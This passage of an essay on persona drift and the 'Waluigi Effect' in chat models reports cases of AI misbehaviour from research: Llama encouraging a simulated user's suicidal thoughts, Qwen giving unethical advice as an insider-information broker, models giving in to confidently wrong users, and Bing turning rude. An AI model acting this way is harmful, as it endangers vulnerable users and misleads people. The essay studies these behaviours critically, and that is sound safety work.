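That figure covers deliberate attacks. The evidence on gradual drift is a few conversations replayed with the same user messages. In one, the original Llama encouraged a simulated user's suicidal thoughts, while the capped version recognized them as signs of serious distress. Because only the capping differed, these cases show that position on the axis contributes to the harmful replies, but not how often capping would help.

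In another conversation, the user told Qwen to play a broker of insider information. Qwen gave unethical advice at first, but returned to the assistant range after several ordinary how-to questions. In half of the runs, it then refused to help with a fake passport. Lu and colleagues see this as evidence of an "Assistant attractor". But how-to questions push the model toward the assistant end, so we don't know whether it would have returned without them.

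### The Waluigi argument

The opposite idea, that a hostile persona is the attractor, comes from *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a 2023 online essay named after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's hero Luigi. The essay treats a language model as a mixture of characters who might be writing the text, and argues that training a model to be helpful makes the exact opposite character easier to bring out. *thoughts on the waluigi effect* separates this from a further claim, that the opposite characters are attractor states, and calls that claim the "Waluigi Collapse Conjecture".

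The conjecture assumes that a hostile character may pretend to be polite, but a truly polite character is never rude. A single rude reply therefore rules out the polite character for good, while polite replies never rule out the hostile one. The essay infers that a long conversation will eventually end with the hostile character. As evidence, it cites early examples of Microsoft's Bing chatbot turning rude and not becoming friendly again.

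Even if a state is impossible to leave, a model that weighs evidence correctly won't necessarily reach it. Suppose a friendly character is always polite, while a hostile one has a 50 percent chance of turning rude at each reply and then stays rude. If the two are equally likely at the start, every polite reply doubles the odds in favor of the friendly one. The probability that the model ever turns rude never exceeds one half, however long the conversation lasts.

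The argument partly holds if the context window is limited. If the window contains only the last ten replies and the model starts from even odds each time, ten polite replies leave a probability of 1/1,025 for the hostile character. The next reply is then rude with probability 1/2,050. That probability stops falling, so a rude reply will eventually come.

Even then, the conclusion holds only if the model never becomes polite again. If it had a 1 percent chance of doing so after each rude reply, it would be rude only about 5 percent of the time in the long run. Whether the hostile state dominates depends on how likely the model is to switch in each direction, which the essay did not measure.

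Later measurements don't support the asymmetry. Qwen returned from its role as a criminal broker, at least with help from the user's questions. In the refusal data of Simhi and colleagues, models switched from answering to refusing 33 percent of the time, but from refusing to answering only 10 percent. On questions where the user confidently stated a wrong answer, a model that had just given in did so again only 25 percent of the time. The unwanted behavior was the less persistent one in the last two cases, although answering a harmful request or giving in to a user isn't the same as adopting a hostile persona.

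The Assistant Axis also gives little support to the idea that the assistant persona has an exact opposite. The far end of the axis includes bards, ghosts and hermits, most of whom are not hostile. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, although the demon gives more harmful answers. A model that leaves the assistant persona is more likely to behave harmfully, but it does not turn into one particular villain.

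Laban and colleagues' results are closest to what the essay describes, since early mistakes persisted. But those mistakes were wrong assumptions about a task, not changes of character. The Bing examples came from a collection of the chatbot's bad behavior, so we can't use them to estimate how often it became friendly again.
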